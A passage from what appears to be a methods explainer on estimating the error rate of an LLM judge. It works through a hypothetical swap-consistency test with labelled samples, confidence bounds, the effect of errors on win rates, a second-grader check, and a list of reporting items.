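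Suppose the labels show that 12 of the 200 agreed verdicts are wrong. The error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%. SCOPE's total is 12 − 20 = −8, well below −1. The stricter upper bound, at 95% confidence, is 9.6%, which also meets a 10% target. The evaluator fixed the acceptance rule in advance, so the bound needs no correction for trying several thresholds.

A 6% error rate implies about 51 consistent errors among the 850 agreed pairs. Using the human labels for all 350 labelled pairs leaves about 39 errors among the other 650. If people had reviewed only the disputed pairs, all 51 would have remained, and the evaluator would have had no estimate of their number.

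The direction of the errors also affects the win rate. If 10 of the 12 errors favour model A and the other two favour model B, A's win rate on the agreed pairs is about 4 points too high. If they split six and six, the errors cancel out and the win rate is about right.

The second grader's results show whether it is worth using on the remaining 650 pairs. Suppose it disagrees with the first grader on 8 of the 12 errors and 20 of the 188 correct verdicts. At those rates, it would flag about 26 errors and 65 correct verdicts in the remaining pairs, so people would review 91 pairs and miss about 13 errors. If it disagreed on only one of the 12 errors, it would find about three. Both estimates are rough because they are based on only 12 known errors.

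Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the error rate among accepted items, the share of all errors that the filter accepts, and how often a consistent error is the same wrong answer in every variant. The third figure is always 100% when there are only two possible verdicts and both orders must agree. Calculating the second also requires the number of errors among the disputed pairs. If the majority of the ten verdicts is wrong on 60 of those pairs, the grader makes about 111 errors in all, and the swap test accepts 46% of them.

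An evaluator should also report:

- the grader's exact version, prompt, settings and tie rule
- the swap disagreement rate, with the disagreement between repeated calls in the same order
- coverage, and what happened to the verdicts that were not accepted
- how the labelled pairs were chosen, how many there were and how often the labellers agreed
- how many of the first grader's known errors the second grader repeated

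A new grader version or a new kind of response needs a fresh labelled sample, because the old error rate may no longer apply.
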